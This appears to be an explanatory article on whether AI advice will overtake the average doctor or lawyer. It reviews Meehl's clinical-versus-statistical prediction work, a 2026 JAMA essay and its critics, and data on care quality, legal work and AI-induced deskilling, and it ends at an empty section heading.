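# Automated expert advice and the average human professional as a benchmark

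## The argument that AI will overtake the average professional

An expert service is advice or work that a client buys because they lack the knowledge to do it themselves, such as a diagnosis, a contract or a tax return. Until recently, a person who needed one had to find a professional, ask a friend, look it up or go without. Since ChatGPT brought large language models to the general public in November 2022, people have also been able to ask one of these programs, which are trained on huge quantities of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. Some economists, doctors and technologists now argue that AI advice must eventually become better than the average doctor's or lawyer's, because AI keeps improving while the quality of human professionals stays about the same.

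### Services the buyer cannot judge

Expert services are what economists call credence goods, meaning that the buyer cannot judge their quality even after receiving them. A shopper, by contrast, can inspect a chair before buying it, and a diner knows by the end of the meal whether the restaurant was good. A patient who takes antibiotics for a sore throat and recovers within a week learns very little about whether the drug helped, because most sore throats clear up anyway. A litigant who loses cannot easily tell a weak lawyer from a weak case. The expert usually both decides what the client needs and supplies it, so a dishonest or careless expert can sell too much, sell too little, or charge for work that nobody did, and the client may never find out.

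In *The Future of the Professions* (2018), the economist Daniel Susskind and his father Richard, who writes on law and technology, describe the professions as an answer to the problem that no one can know everything. In what they call a grand bargain, citizens and the state give professionals such as doctors and lawyers the right, often exclusive, to provide certain services, and trust them in return to look after the knowledge involved. They think this bargain is working less well over time, because professional work is opaque to laypeople, sometimes unavoidably, and the best expertise reaches only a lucky few.

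If clients cannot tell which practitioners are good, they can expect roughly average work from the licensed professional they choose. This makes the average-professional benchmark, meaning the mean quality of licensed practitioners' work on a task, a natural threshold for AI to pass. But someone who cannot judge a doctor's diagnosis cannot judge a chatbot's either, so user satisfaction is weak evidence that AI has passed it.

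### The premises and the crossing

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The quality of human professionals stays roughly level.
2. The quality of AI advice is rising.
3. A single scale can measure both.
4. The rise will continue at least until AI reaches the human level.
5. Passing the average professional is what matters when people decide whether to rely on AI.

The first four give a forecast, that one line will cross another. Only with the fifth does the forecast tell anyone what to do.

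A simple model expresses the forecast. Suppose the quality of professionals on some task starts with mean *H* and standard deviation *s*. If quality follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of practitioners lie within one *s* of the mean. Let *A(t)* be the quality of AI after *t* years. AI matches the average professional when *A(t)* equals the professional mean at that time. If AI starts at *A*₀ and gains *g* points a year while the professional mean rises by *h*, this takes (*H* − *A*₀) / (*g* − *h*) years.

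In an invented example, professionals have a mean score *H* of 60 with a standard deviation *s* of 10, while AI scores 50 and gains 5 points a year. If professionals' scores stay the same, AI passes their mean after 2 years. The 90th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, here at 72.8, and AI passes that after about 4.6 years. The table varies these assumptions.

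| Invented case | Years until AI passes the mean | Years until AI passes the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| AI gains 5 a year, professionals level | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| AI gains 5 a year, professionals gain 2 | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| AI gains 5 a year, professionals lose 1 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| AI gains 5 in the first year and half as much each year after, professionals level | never | never |

The argument does not need human quality to stay level. Even if professionals improve, AI will still catch them if it improves faster for long enough. The premise that AI's rise continues cannot be relaxed in the same way. In the last row, the yearly gains (5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on) add up to 10, so AI approaches 60 but never passes it. The first year alone would not distinguish that row from the top one.

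AI also overtakes different professionals at different times. At the start of the example, with a score of 50, AI is already better than about 16 percent of practitioners, and their clients would gain by switching at once. Clients of someone at the 90th percentile would do better to wait more than four years. AI's performance can also vary widely between cases, which an average score doesn't show. A system that scores 70 on thirteen cases and 0 on the fourteenth averages 65, which beats the human mean, yet a client might sensibly prefer a doctor who reliably scores 60.

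### From Meehl's formulas to the "AI fallacy"

Psychologists were comparing experts with mechanical rules decades before chatbots existed. In 1954 Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which asked whether a clinician who thinks a case over predicts better than a formula applied to the same facts. The formulas were crude. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the earliest comparison to the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who in 1928 studied 3,000 Illinois offenders and counted how many of 21 factors favoured each man's success on parole. Prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting success but markedly worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students'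 grades after reading each student's test scores and eight-page personal record and then interviewing the student. An equation using only an aptitude score and the high school record did about as well for women and better for men.

Meehl found about 20 such studies, and by Grove and Meehl's count the formula equalled or beat the clinician in every one. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a later meta-analysis of 136 studies by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl report that 64 of those studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly equal and 8 favoured the clinician, where "favoured" means a gap about as large as 60 percent of predictions right against 50. In most of the studies the humans had all the formula's information and more, which if anything gave them an advantage. Their years of training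 and experience made little or no difference to their accuracy.

This is strong evidence that machines can beat trained people at a task those people regard as their own, but it covers only a narrow kind of task. The computer scientist Benjamin Recht (2025) points out in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl considered only questions with a short list of possible answers and facts that someone had already put into machine-readable form. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. His argument also didn't rely on a trend, because his formulas were already outperforming trained people.

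Recht also argues that the contest was rigged in favour of formulas, because everyone agreed to score the forecasters by their average over many cases. Suppose that 70 of every 100 parolees with identical records succeed. The Brier score, a common penalty for forecasts, squares the gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for success, 0 for failure). A forecast of 0.7 for all of them earns an average penalty of 0.21, a forecast of 0.9 earns 0.25, and no single number does better than 0.7. If forecasts are scored by their average and people with the same record must get the same forecast, the best forecast is the past rate, which is what a formula supplies. Meehl had anticipated the objection that a clinician can notice something the formula leaves out. In his example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg, and a clinician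 would notice. Meehl's answer was to count how often clinicians are right when they claim to have spotted a broken leg. Recht's point is about averaging over *cases*, not about using the average *professional* as the benchmark, but it bears on the premise of a common scale because the choice of scale helps determine who wins.

Meehl's results left a large area of work, the open-ended kind that calls for judgment, where professionals could still seem safe from machines. The Susskinds argue that they are not safe there either. They use the term "AI fallacy" for the belief that a machine can match experts only by copying how experts think, and they admit to having held it. In the 1980s Richard Susskind helped build a legal advice program by getting the leading authority on a British statute to explain his reasoning step by step. Great chess players cannot explain their reasoning, so the Susskinds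 assumed that no program would beat the world champion. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, considering up to 330 million moves a second without imitating how he thought.

They apply the lesson to judgment by asking what problem judgment solves for the client, rather than how a machine could exercise it. Their answer is uncertainty, which a machine may handle better by searching more cases than any practitioner will see in a lifetime. According to the Open Legal Blog Archive's account of his recent book, Richard Susskind has since recast the dispute as one between "process-thinkers", who care how a system works, and "outcome-thinkers", who care what it delivers.

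The AI fallacy is a real fallacy, and exposing it removes one reason to expect AI to stall below the human level, but it gives no reason to expect AI to keep improving. The Susskinds based that expectation on the growth of computing power and on case studies. They also insisted that machines take over tasks one at a time, and seldom whole jobs. On their view, AI overtakes professionals separately on each task, so a doctor might be far behind AI on one task and comfortably ahead on another.

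### The case in JAMA

The fullest recent version of the argument appeared in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, Neal Khosla, who runs the virtual clinic Curai Health, and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, puts the crossing in the past for a good part of medicine. Generative AI, they write, already "rivals or outperforms" licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks:

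- drawing out the relevant information from a patient
- listing the possible diagnoses
- choosing diagnostic tests
- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
- managing chronic diseases

They rest this on studies published since January 2024, most of which used simulated cases.

They expect the gap to widen because AI is improving quickly and physicians who rely on it may lose their own skills, which is known as deskilling. The table's third row covers this case, where professionals get worse.

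Emanuel and colleagues also argue, beyond the five premises, that when AI alone is consistently better than the human alone, adding a human to catch its errors makes the result worse. Emanuel explains in Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026) that the better AI gets, the more likely it is that a doctor who overrules it is the one making the mistake. In a hypothetical case where AI is right 999 times out of 1,000 and the supervising doctor wrongly overrules 1 percent of its correct answers, the doctor adds about ten errors and can remove at most one. But this result depends on the assumed 1 percent. A doctor who caught the one error and wrongly overruled fewer than one correct answer in a thousand would still improve on AI alone.

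The four authors therefore forecast that superior autonomous AI will likely be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. They conclude that AI alone may soon give better care at the five tasks than physicians or physician-led hybrids, an outcome they call "unsettling" but probable.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists the main caveats that proponents concede. Little of the evidence comes from live clinical encounters, and the rules on liability, regulation and payment make such evidence hard to collect. A few recent studies still found that physicians matched or beat AI, for instance on cases with atypical features. Language models remain unpredictable when testers deliberately try to make them fail. Surgery, childbirth and other physical work stay with people. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?*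 (2026) reports that proponents also exempt radiology, where they accept that physicians and AI working together get the best results.

They set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, on the grounds that 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. This is a fair reply if AI is improving as fast as they think. But the models in the studies they rely on are also out of date, as epocrates notes, so the case for today's systems is partly an extrapolation, whether or not it favours those systems. Emanuel made a more awkward admission to Southwick about how often doctors misdiagnose: "We know it's high, but we don't know exactly how high." The misdiagnosis rate is a large part of *H*, and without a good measurement of it, it is hard to say when AI will overtake the average doctor.

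Two of the four authors stand to profit if the forecast comes true. Neal Khosla's company sells AI-based primary care, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both that company and OpenAI. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. The Medical Republic's hostile commentary, *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, points out Emanuel's role and complains that a press release described an opinion piece as a peer-reviewed study. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, and that the central claim is perfectly possible whoever makes it. The authors' financial interests are a reason to check which studies they chose, but don't make any premise false.

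### Which premise the critics reject

None of the main critics bases their case on AI failing to improve. Robert Wachter, a physician whose book *A Giant Leap* is the essay's chief target, sounds as impressed by AI as the essay's authors. In KevinMD's *Gradually then suddenly* (2026), a podcast interview, he calls AI the first technology he has seen that challenges what it means to be a patient, a doctor or a nurse. But he expects the top tier of care to come from physicians who use AI, and AI-only care to be medicine's "economy class", a phrase Emanuel and colleagues quote from him.

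In terms of the model, Wachter denies that the human line is level, because professionals can use AI too. The quality of a professional who uses AI can be written as *A(t)* + *b*, where *b* is what the professional adds. If *b* is positive, AI alone never catches up, however fast it improves, because every gain also lifts the professional. If *b* is negative, a professional using AI does worse than AI alone. Wachter and Emanuel disagree about the sign of *b*, and they could do so even if they agreed on every figure for AI alone and doctors alone.

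Others side with Wachter. *The augmented physician*, a journal article, presents AI as an extension of the doctor's cognition in a field with too much information for one person to master. The cardiologist Eric Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, hopes that AI will take over clerical work and leave doctors more time for patients. Grove and Meehl replied to an early form of this position, held by clinicians who said that they used both methods. They said that the two methods often disagree, and since a dean cannot both admit and reject the same applicant, one has to prevail. The combination is therefore only as good as the professional's judgment about when to defer. Some doctors doubt the arrangement for other reasons. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argue that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and that patients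 cannot count on it as a failsafe.

The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that AI assists. Its chief executive, John Whyte, goes further than Wachter and objects to measuring doctors and AI on the same scale. He grants that Emanuel may be right about the tasks, but says in a remark quoted by The Medical Republic that "medicine is not a collection of tasks". In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, he asks whether anyone with chest pain really wants a language model to treat them in the emergency room. The Association's new framework gives physicians the job of weighing competing risks against each patient's circumstances and goals. Whyte's objection is serious if these factors affect how patients fare and the studies leave them out. It is much weaker if it rests on how medicine is defined, since a patient who wants the right diagnosis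 may not care whether producing it counts as practising medicine.

The American College of Physicians wants AI to complement doctors' reasoning, not supplant it, and to keep "a supportive role in clinical decision-making." This is largely a claim about who ought to decide. Someone could accept all the forecasts in the JAMA essay and still believe, on grounds of accountability, that doctors should decide, though patients would lose more as AI's lead over doctors grew.

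*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* raises the objection to the common scale that is easiest to test. Healthcare researchers distinguish process measures, which record whether the right steps were taken, from outcome measures, which record whether the patient ended up better off. Hospitals spent decades improving their process scores and learned that better scores do not always mean better care. Ranji says most of the evidence in the JAMA essay concerns processes, such as gathering information, choosing tests and following guidelines. He cites a trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans but not the rate of treatment failure. Topol similarly wrote that the claim "remains unproven" because the studies were not of real-world medicine. Both critics hold that nobody has yet compared AI with the average doctor on outcomes, though neither has shown that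 AI would do worse.

The remaining dispute is whether the average professional is the right benchmark. It is too low for a patient who already has an excellent doctor. Many professionals will feel that this describes their own patients, and Grove and Meehl were scathing about clinicians who gave that reply without ever having kept a record of their hits and misses. Clients find it even harder to judge, because they are buying a credence good and have no record to consult. For people who cannot get a professional at all, the benchmark is too high, because AI need only beat a web search or no advice. The physician Isaac Kohane has put the question as "Compared with what?", and the Susskinds stress how many people have no access to a professional.

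The public may apply another standard. Emanuel concedes to Southwick that people forgive a death by human error more readily than a death by machine. If they act on that feeling, they won't let AI practise alone until it is much better than the average doctor, so how far it surpasses that doctor will matter more than when it does so.

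## How good human professionals are, and whether they improve

The importance of the claim that professionals stay about as good as they are now depends on how good they are and how much they differ from one another. If they already did almost everything right, AI could never beat them by much. For American medicine, researchers have patchy measurements of how good professionals are, how much they differ, and how their performance changes over time. For law, researchers have measured quality and variation in a few places, but not change over time.

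### How much recommended care patients receive

For *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (2003), McGlynn, Asch and colleagues telephoned a random sample of adults in 12 metropolitan areas and obtained medical records for 6,712 of them. Nurses checked the records against 439 indicators covering 30 conditions and preventive care. Each indicator was a step that expert panels had rated as valid, such as referring an alcoholic for treatment or avoiding long bed rest for back pain. Patients received these steps on 54.9 percent of the nearly 99,000 occasions when they were eligible for them. The rate was nearly the same for preventive care, acute illness and chronic disease.

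Doctors left out recommended care far more often than they gave too much care. The team put underuse at 46.3 percent and overuse, meaning potentially harmful care that no guideline called for, at 11.3 percent.

Other studies found similarly low figures. *Measuring and Improving Quality in the US* (McGlynn, 2020) describes an early study in which 57 percent of the hospital care given to members of a New York trade union met the standards of its day, and another in Hawaii in which care after discharge met the standards 41 percent of the time. The standards differed, so these results can't establish a trend, but reviewers repeatedly found large shortfalls.

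The 54.9 percent figure could be too high or too low. Only 37 percent of eligible adults ended up in the sample, and they used more health care than those who dropped out, which may have raised the figure. Records also omit some of the care patients receive. Among elderly participants, 15 percent had a flu vaccination noted in a chart, while 85 percent said they had received one. The team used patients' own reports to correct for this where it could, and thought another method of collecting data might have raised the scores by as much as 10 points. A range of 55 to 65 percent is probably fair for around the year 2000.

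This measures *usual care*, the care patients receive in practice rather than the care guidelines prescribe. It does not quite measure the average doctor's skill. Participants had seen an average of 2.6 providers each, and some steps will have been missed because a patient never came back or an insurer would not pay. An AI that recommended every step on the list would score close to 100 percent as an adviser, but its patients might still receive only 60 percent of the care.

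### Differences between conditions, cities and doctors

The average hides large differences between conditions. Patients received 78.7 percent of recommended care for cataracts, 64.7 percent for high blood pressure, 45.4 percent for diabetes, 24.7 percent for atrial fibrillation (a common heart rhythm disorder) and 10.5 percent for alcohol dependence. If an AI's patients reliably received 60 percent, those with atrial fibrillation would get much better care, but those with cataracts would get worse care.

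Geography mattered much less. In the same project, according to McGlynn, the worst city (Little Rock, Arkansas) scored 51 percent and the best (Seattle) 59 percent. No city was best or worst on everything, and neither income nor the supply of doctors explained the differences.

It is harder to establish whether the individual doctor matters, because doctors share patients, clinics and insurers. McGlynn cites one study that attributed 39 to 49 percent of the variation in performance to physicians, depending on the measure, compared with 13 to 24 percent to the medical group and 12 to 26 percent to the local area. Studies with other measures and settings have produced different results. These figures are only shares of the variation, so they don't show how many points separate a good doctor from a bad one, which a patient deciding whether to switch to AI would need to know.

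### Outpatient care from 2002 to 2013

After 2003, insurers and the government tried hard to raise these scores by publishing them, paying bonuses for good ones and subsidising electronic records. A 2016 study by Levine and colleagues, summarised in MDedge's *Quality of outpatient care has not improved consistently since 2002*, looked for improvement. It used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which collects data each year from a nationally representative sample of Americans and from their clinicians, hospitals, pharmacies and employers. The yearly samples ranged from 20,679 to 26,509 adults. The researchers combined 39 clinical measures into nine composites, five for underuse and four for overuse. A higher score is better in every row.

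| Composite | 2002 to 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended medical treatment | 36% to 42% | better |
| Recommended counselling | 43% to 50% | better |
| Recommended cancer screening | 73% to 75% | better |
| Recommended diagnostic and preventive testing | 76% | none |
| Recommended diabetes care | 68% | none |
| Avoiding inappropriate cancer screening | 47% to 51% | better |
| Avoiding inappropriate imaging | 90% | none |
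| Avoiding inappropriate medical treatments | 92% to 89% | worse |
| Avoiding inappropriate antibiotics | 50% to 44% | worse |

Of the nine composites, four rose, two fell and three did not change. The simple average of these changes was a gain of about one point over eleven years. On this measure, human professionals improved by roughly 0.1 points a year, which is practically flat.

Individual measures changed much more. The share of heart failure patients on recommended drugs rose from 41 to 65 percent, and the share of stroke patients on statins rose from 34 to 57 percent, while breast cancer screening fell from 81 to 77 percent. So doctors can change what they do quite fast, by two percentage points a year or more, but they didn't do so on every measure.

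Over the same decade, the share of patients who rated their overall care highly rose from 72 to 77 percent, and the share who rated their doctors' communication highly rose from 55 to 63 percent. Anyone relying on these ratings would have concluded that care was improving, even though doctors became more likely to prescribe antibiotics inappropriately. One would expect this with a credence good, whose quality buyers struggle to judge even after receiving it.

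McGlynn argued in an invited commentary that the study's measures changed over time and were not valid for the whole decade, so they did not necessarily reflect current best practice. The study used only 46 measures, including seven about patients' experience, and the researchers had chosen them because they could be scored with existing data, not because they were the most important. She concluded that nobody could yet say how good American care was in 2013.

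Her first point casts doubt on the measured trend as well as the measured level. If the advice on screening changes halfway through the decade, a doctor who follows the new advice can look worse on the old measure. This may explain some of the fall in breast screening, since a federal panel recommended less of it in 2009. Her other points are mostly about how much of medicine the study covered. Doctors could have improved a lot at things nobody measured, but these points give no particular reason to think so.

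Other data on outpatient care over time are just as uneven. McGlynn reports from insurers' figures that blood pressure control rose from 39 to 62 percent of patients in one type of plan between 1999 and 2017, while control of blood sugar stayed near 60 percent. Saxena, Ramamoorthy and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in quality of primary care in the United States, 2007–2016*, counted hospital admissions that good primary care should prevent. Adjusted for age, these fell by 17.8 percent, and those for pneumonia fell by 38.6 percent. But admissions for short-term complications of diabetes rose by 46.9 percent, and amputations among diabetics by 15.1 percent. Admissions reflect what patients care about better than a checklist does, but they also depend on how ill the population is. Saxena and colleagues suspect that rising obesity contributed to the diabetes figures.

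In the broadest tally, from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, 43.8 percent of the 176 quality measures with enough data since 2000 had improved, 48.8 percent were unchanged and 7.4 percent had worsened, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Only 44% of quality measures have improved since 2000*. In a later edition, 45 percent of all measures and 57 percent of patient safety measures were improving, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AHRQ Chartbook Highlights Areas of Progress, Weakness on Patient Safety*. These counts don't distinguish small gains from large ones, so they support the claim that care is improving slowly and unevenly but can't give a rate of improvement.

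### Are hospitals getting safer?

The strongest evidence that professional performance has improved comes from hospitals. In a 2022 study, Eldridge and colleagues examined the records of 244,542 patients in 3,156 American hospitals for 21 kinds of adverse event, such as drug reactions, infections, falls and pressure sores. Between 2010 and 2019, the number of events per 1,000 discharges fell from 218 to 139 for heart attack patients, from 168 to 116 for heart failure, from 195 to 119 for pneumonia and from 204 to 130 for major surgery. Adjusted for differences between patients and hospitals, the risk fell by 5 to 7 percent a year in these groups. For all other patients, the raw rate stayed at 70 from 2012 to 2019, but the adjusted risk fell by about 3 percent a year.

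The inspector general of the US health department found much less improvement in hospital care over almost the same years, so the premise of level quality is not plainly wrong there. For HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, nurses and then physicians read the records of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. They found that 25 percent had suffered harm, compared with 27 percent in a similar study of October 2008. The physicians judged 43 percent of the harmful events preventable.

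Samples of this size have a margin of error of about three points, so the inspector general's two studies cannot rule out a modest improvement, but they are hard to reconcile with a fall of a third or more in all harm. The most likely explanation is that the two teams counted different things. Eldridge's team looked for 21 named events, while the inspector general's reviewers recorded any harm they found, including temporary harm. Only 5 percent of the events the reviewers found were on the list that Medicare uses when it cuts payments to hospitals with high rates of harm. Hospitals may well have become much better at preventing the events that somebody counts without improving much on the rest.

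AHRQ PSNet's *A recent two-fold increase in medical adverse event deaths among US inpatients* (2022) summarises a study of death certificates in which deaths attributed to medical adverse events rose by nearly 16 percent a year from 2014 to 2019. The rise may reflect changes in what people choose to write on certificates rather than changes in care, because those habits can change faster than care does.

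Newer figures are on the whole encouraging. ASPE's *Environmental Scan on Targeting Improvements in Patient Safety Through Alternative Payment Models* (2026), a contractor's review for the health department, reports that the share of Medicare hospital stays with an adverse event fell from 7 percent in 2021 to 5 percent in 2023. The starting year fell in the pandemic, when hospitals were under unusual strain, so some of this may be recovery. (That these figures are so far below 25 percent shows how much depends on the definition of harm.)

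DeRienzo, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Postpandemic Recovery of Case Mix Index and Risk-Adjusted Mortality in US Hospitals*, compared deaths in 715 hospitals with the number expected from how ill the patients were. The ratio of actual to expected deaths fell from 1.00 in late 2019 to 0.80 in early 2024, with all the decline coming after the third quarter of 2021. That would be a very large improvement for four years, but the expected number is based on the diagnoses that hospitals record. If hospitals record more illness for the same patients, expected deaths rise and the ratio falls without anyone getting better care. The researchers acknowledge that changes in coding could bias the result. They work for the American Hospital Association and for Vizient, the company that owns the data.

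A single diagnosis with a hard outcome leaves less room for this. *Acute Myocardial Infarction in Medicare Beneficiaries During and After the COVID-19 Pandemic* covers more than a million heart attacks. In-hospital mortality was 6.9 percent in 2018 and 2019 and 7.1 percent in 2022 and 2023, and the odds of death were the same after adjustment. Ninety-day mortality went from 15.5 to 15.4 percent. Overall, the evidence suggests that American medicine is improving slowly in some areas and not improving in others. Outpatient care has stayed roughly level over a decade, but the infections and falls that hospitals have worked on have become less common.

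### How a level average can hide movement

Even where average performance stays the same, individual doctors' performance may change. *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed 62 evaluations that related doctors' knowledge or performance to their age or years in practice. In 32 of them, longer-serving doctors did worse on everything measured, and in another 13 they did worse on some measures. Only two found that performance improved with experience on any measure without later declining.

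Most of those evaluations measured knowledge or adherence to guidelines. *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017) examined deaths, using about 737,000 Medicare admissions under hospitalists. These doctors work only in hospitals and usually take whichever patients arrive on their shift, so older and younger doctors in the same hospital treat similar people. Within 30 days, 10.8 percent of patients died when the doctor was under 40 and 12.1 percent when the doctor was 60 or over, or about one extra death for every 77 patients. The difference disappeared among doctors who treated many patients, which suggests that keeping in practice may protect against whatever causes it.

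It is tempting to infer that the profession as a whole must be declining, or that it stays level only because the young replace the old. Neither follows, as a little algebra shows. Suppose that doctors work for 40 years, that each year's graduates start *c* points better than the last, and that every doctor loses *d* points a year after starting. If their ages are evenly spread, the average doctor is 20 years into a career, and average quality in year *t* is

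*E* + *ct* − 20(*c* + *d*),

where *E* is the starting quality of the graduates of year 0. The individual decline *d* makes the average lower, but it doesn't make it fall over time. The trend is *c* alone.

Comparing old and young doctors at one moment gives only the sum *c* + *d*. If doctors 30 years into their careers score 15 points below new ones, it could be that every doctor loses half a point a year and new graduates are no better than earlier ones, which would keep the average flat. It could also be that no doctor gets worse and each year's graduates are half a point better than the last, which would raise the average by 5 points a decade. Tsugawa's team could not tell which explanation was right, and said that the difference might reflect when doctors trained as well as how they aged. The finding that older doctors do worse therefore doesn't show whether the profession's average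 is flat or rising.

Advances in medical knowledge can improve care without raising doctors' scores. A new drug can make doctors of every age more effective at once, but it also changes the guidelines they are tested against. A doctor who followed 55 percent of the recommendations in both 2000 and 2020 has a flat score, but her patients are better off if the recommendations have improved. A score against current guidelines is fair for comparing her with an AI in the same year, but it is a poor measure of whether her patients are doing better than their parents did.

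### What doctors know and what they do

In the RAND study that McGlynn led, counselling and education had the lowest scores. Patients received 18.3 percent of the recommended steps of this kind, such as advice to stop smoking, compared with 68.6 percent of those involving medication. Most doctors almost certainly knew that smoking is bad for the lungs. Researchers call this a know-do gap, the difference between what practitioners would say is right and what they do with a patient.

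McGlynn thinks working conditions explain much of why doctors fall short. She says that matching one patient's needs to everything worth recommending, in a series of short and unplanned visits, "exceeds the capacity of the human brain." ASPE cites research in which about 96 percent of medical errors were omissions, or failures to do the right thing, and lists fatigue, interruptions and overload among the causes.

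If that is right, better organisation should raise quality without better doctors, and in some cases it has. Kaiser Permanente, the health system where McGlynn works, raised the share of its hypertensive patients in Northern California with controlled blood pressure from 44 percent in 2000 to 90 percent in 2013. It set up a register of these patients, kept a guideline up to date and had its leaders push for results. ASPE credits a federal programme built on a checklist with cutting one kind of bloodstream infection by 41 percent in more than a thousand intensive care units.

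One comparison suggests that the gap may be smaller than these examples imply. McGlynn and colleagues report that researchers scored doctors on four conditions in three ways: from their records, from vignettes (written cases used in place of real patients), and from the reports of actors who visited them posing as patients. Vignette scores were 5 points higher than record scores, as a know-do gap would predict. But scores from the actors' reports were another 5 points higher, so doctors seemed to do more in the consulting room than they wrote down on the test. The actors were somewhat generous, crediting doctors with steps that audio recordings did not confirm. Still, part of the apparent gap must be poor record-keeping. The rest may lie mostly outside single-complaint visits like the actors', since a real patient who comes about a sore knee may also be overdue for a blood test.

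This distinction affects what it means for AI to outperform doctors. Vignettes test what doctors know, or at least what they produce in a quiet hour with one case in front of them, so an AI that scores higher has outperformed them under those conditions. When an AI does better than usual care, the reason may only be that it never runs out of time. That would be a real benefit to patients, but a clinic might get much of it more cheaply from a register and a checklist.

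### Wills and murder trials

Good evidence on the quality of lawyers' work is scarce, because lawyers rarely leave anything like a medical record for outsiders to score. In 2011 the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, commissioned a mystery-shopping study with other bodies, *Understanding the consumer experience of will-writing services*. Experts assessed about a hundred of the wills written for the shoppers and failed roughly one in four. Solicitors' wills failed about as often as those from will-writing companies, which needed no licence.

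A will is a nearly pure credence good, because the client is dead by the time anyone discovers a mistake. A failure rate of a quarter on a routine document is a low standard for AI to beat. The finding that a licence made no difference is less reliable, because each group had only a few dozen wills and the study might easily have missed a 15-point advantage for solicitors.

The best evidence on how much lawyers differ in skill comes from Philadelphia. Comparing lawyers by their results normally fails because good lawyers attract different cases. But from 1993, the city's courts assigned roughly every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the public defenders' office, and appointed private lawyers for the others. The assignment had almost nothing to do with the case, so it was close to a random experiment. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer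 Make?*, found that the public defenders' clients were 19 percent less likely to be convicted of murder and 62 percent less likely to receive a life sentence than those with appointed private lawyers, and that their expected time in prison was 24 percent shorter.

These are enormous differences between two groups of licensed lawyers doing the same work in the same courts. Anderson and Heaton attribute them to working conditions rather than talent. The appointed lawyers earned low fees that gave them little reason to prepare, depended on judges for future appointments and worked largely alone, whereas the defenders had salaries and colleagues. As with blood pressure at Kaiser Permanente, the way professionals' work was organized seems to have mattered a great deal. The differences also make "the average lawyer" an awkward benchmark, because each defendant in Philadelphia got one kind of lawyer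 or the other. An AI that performed between the two would have been better for the four in five defendants who had appointed lawyers and worse for the one in five who had defenders.

There is no evidence on whether lawyers are getting better or worse, so any claim that their quality is level is an assumption. No published time series tracks the quality of legal work as the federal reports track American medicine. Complaints and negligence claims depend on clients noticing that something went wrong. Bar examination results measure what people know when they enter the profession, not how they practise. Win rates would not help even if someone collected them, because one side's gain in a lawsuit is the other's loss. If every lawyer became twice as good overnight, the average win rate would stay the same.

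### When professionals start using AI

All the trends above date from before professionals used AI much. Now that they do, their work with AI may improve while their unaided skill declines. ASPE already lists overdependence on technology among the causes of safety errors.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence so far that unaided skill can fall. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works, and afterwards did some examinations with it and some without. The researchers compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

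Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it persisted after adjustment for the patients' age and sex and other factors. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suspect that people who are used to being shown where to look become less attentive without that help.

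That is a large effect for three months, and AI may not have caused all of it. The study was observational and had no comparison centres without AI, so other changes over the same period could be responsible. For example, the workload rose from 795 examinations to 1,382, counting those done with AI, and hurried doctors miss more. The detection rate with AI was also 25.3 percent, lower than the doctors' unaided rate a few months earlier. The gap is small enough to be chance, but if AI helped at all, one would expect the aided rate to be higher than the old unaided one. The lower rate therefore hints that something else was reducing detection in the later period. The study also did not show whether the doctors had lost a skill or had only become less attentive, which a week without AI might fix.

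If the effect is real, AI could overtake unaided professionals partly because the professionals got worse, and patients would gain little from that. A doctor's unaided skill matters a great deal when the AI is unavailable or when the doctor has to notice that it is wrong, but hardly matters otherwise.

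## How AI work is compared fairly with professional work

Most claims that AI matches or beats professionals come from studies that give both the same tasks and compare the results. A study's human baseline consists of the people who took part and the conditions they worked under. Researchers have to choose the tasks, recruit the people, decide what each side may use, grade the work and combine the grades into a single number. Each choice can favour one side, often unintentionally.

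### Choosing the tasks

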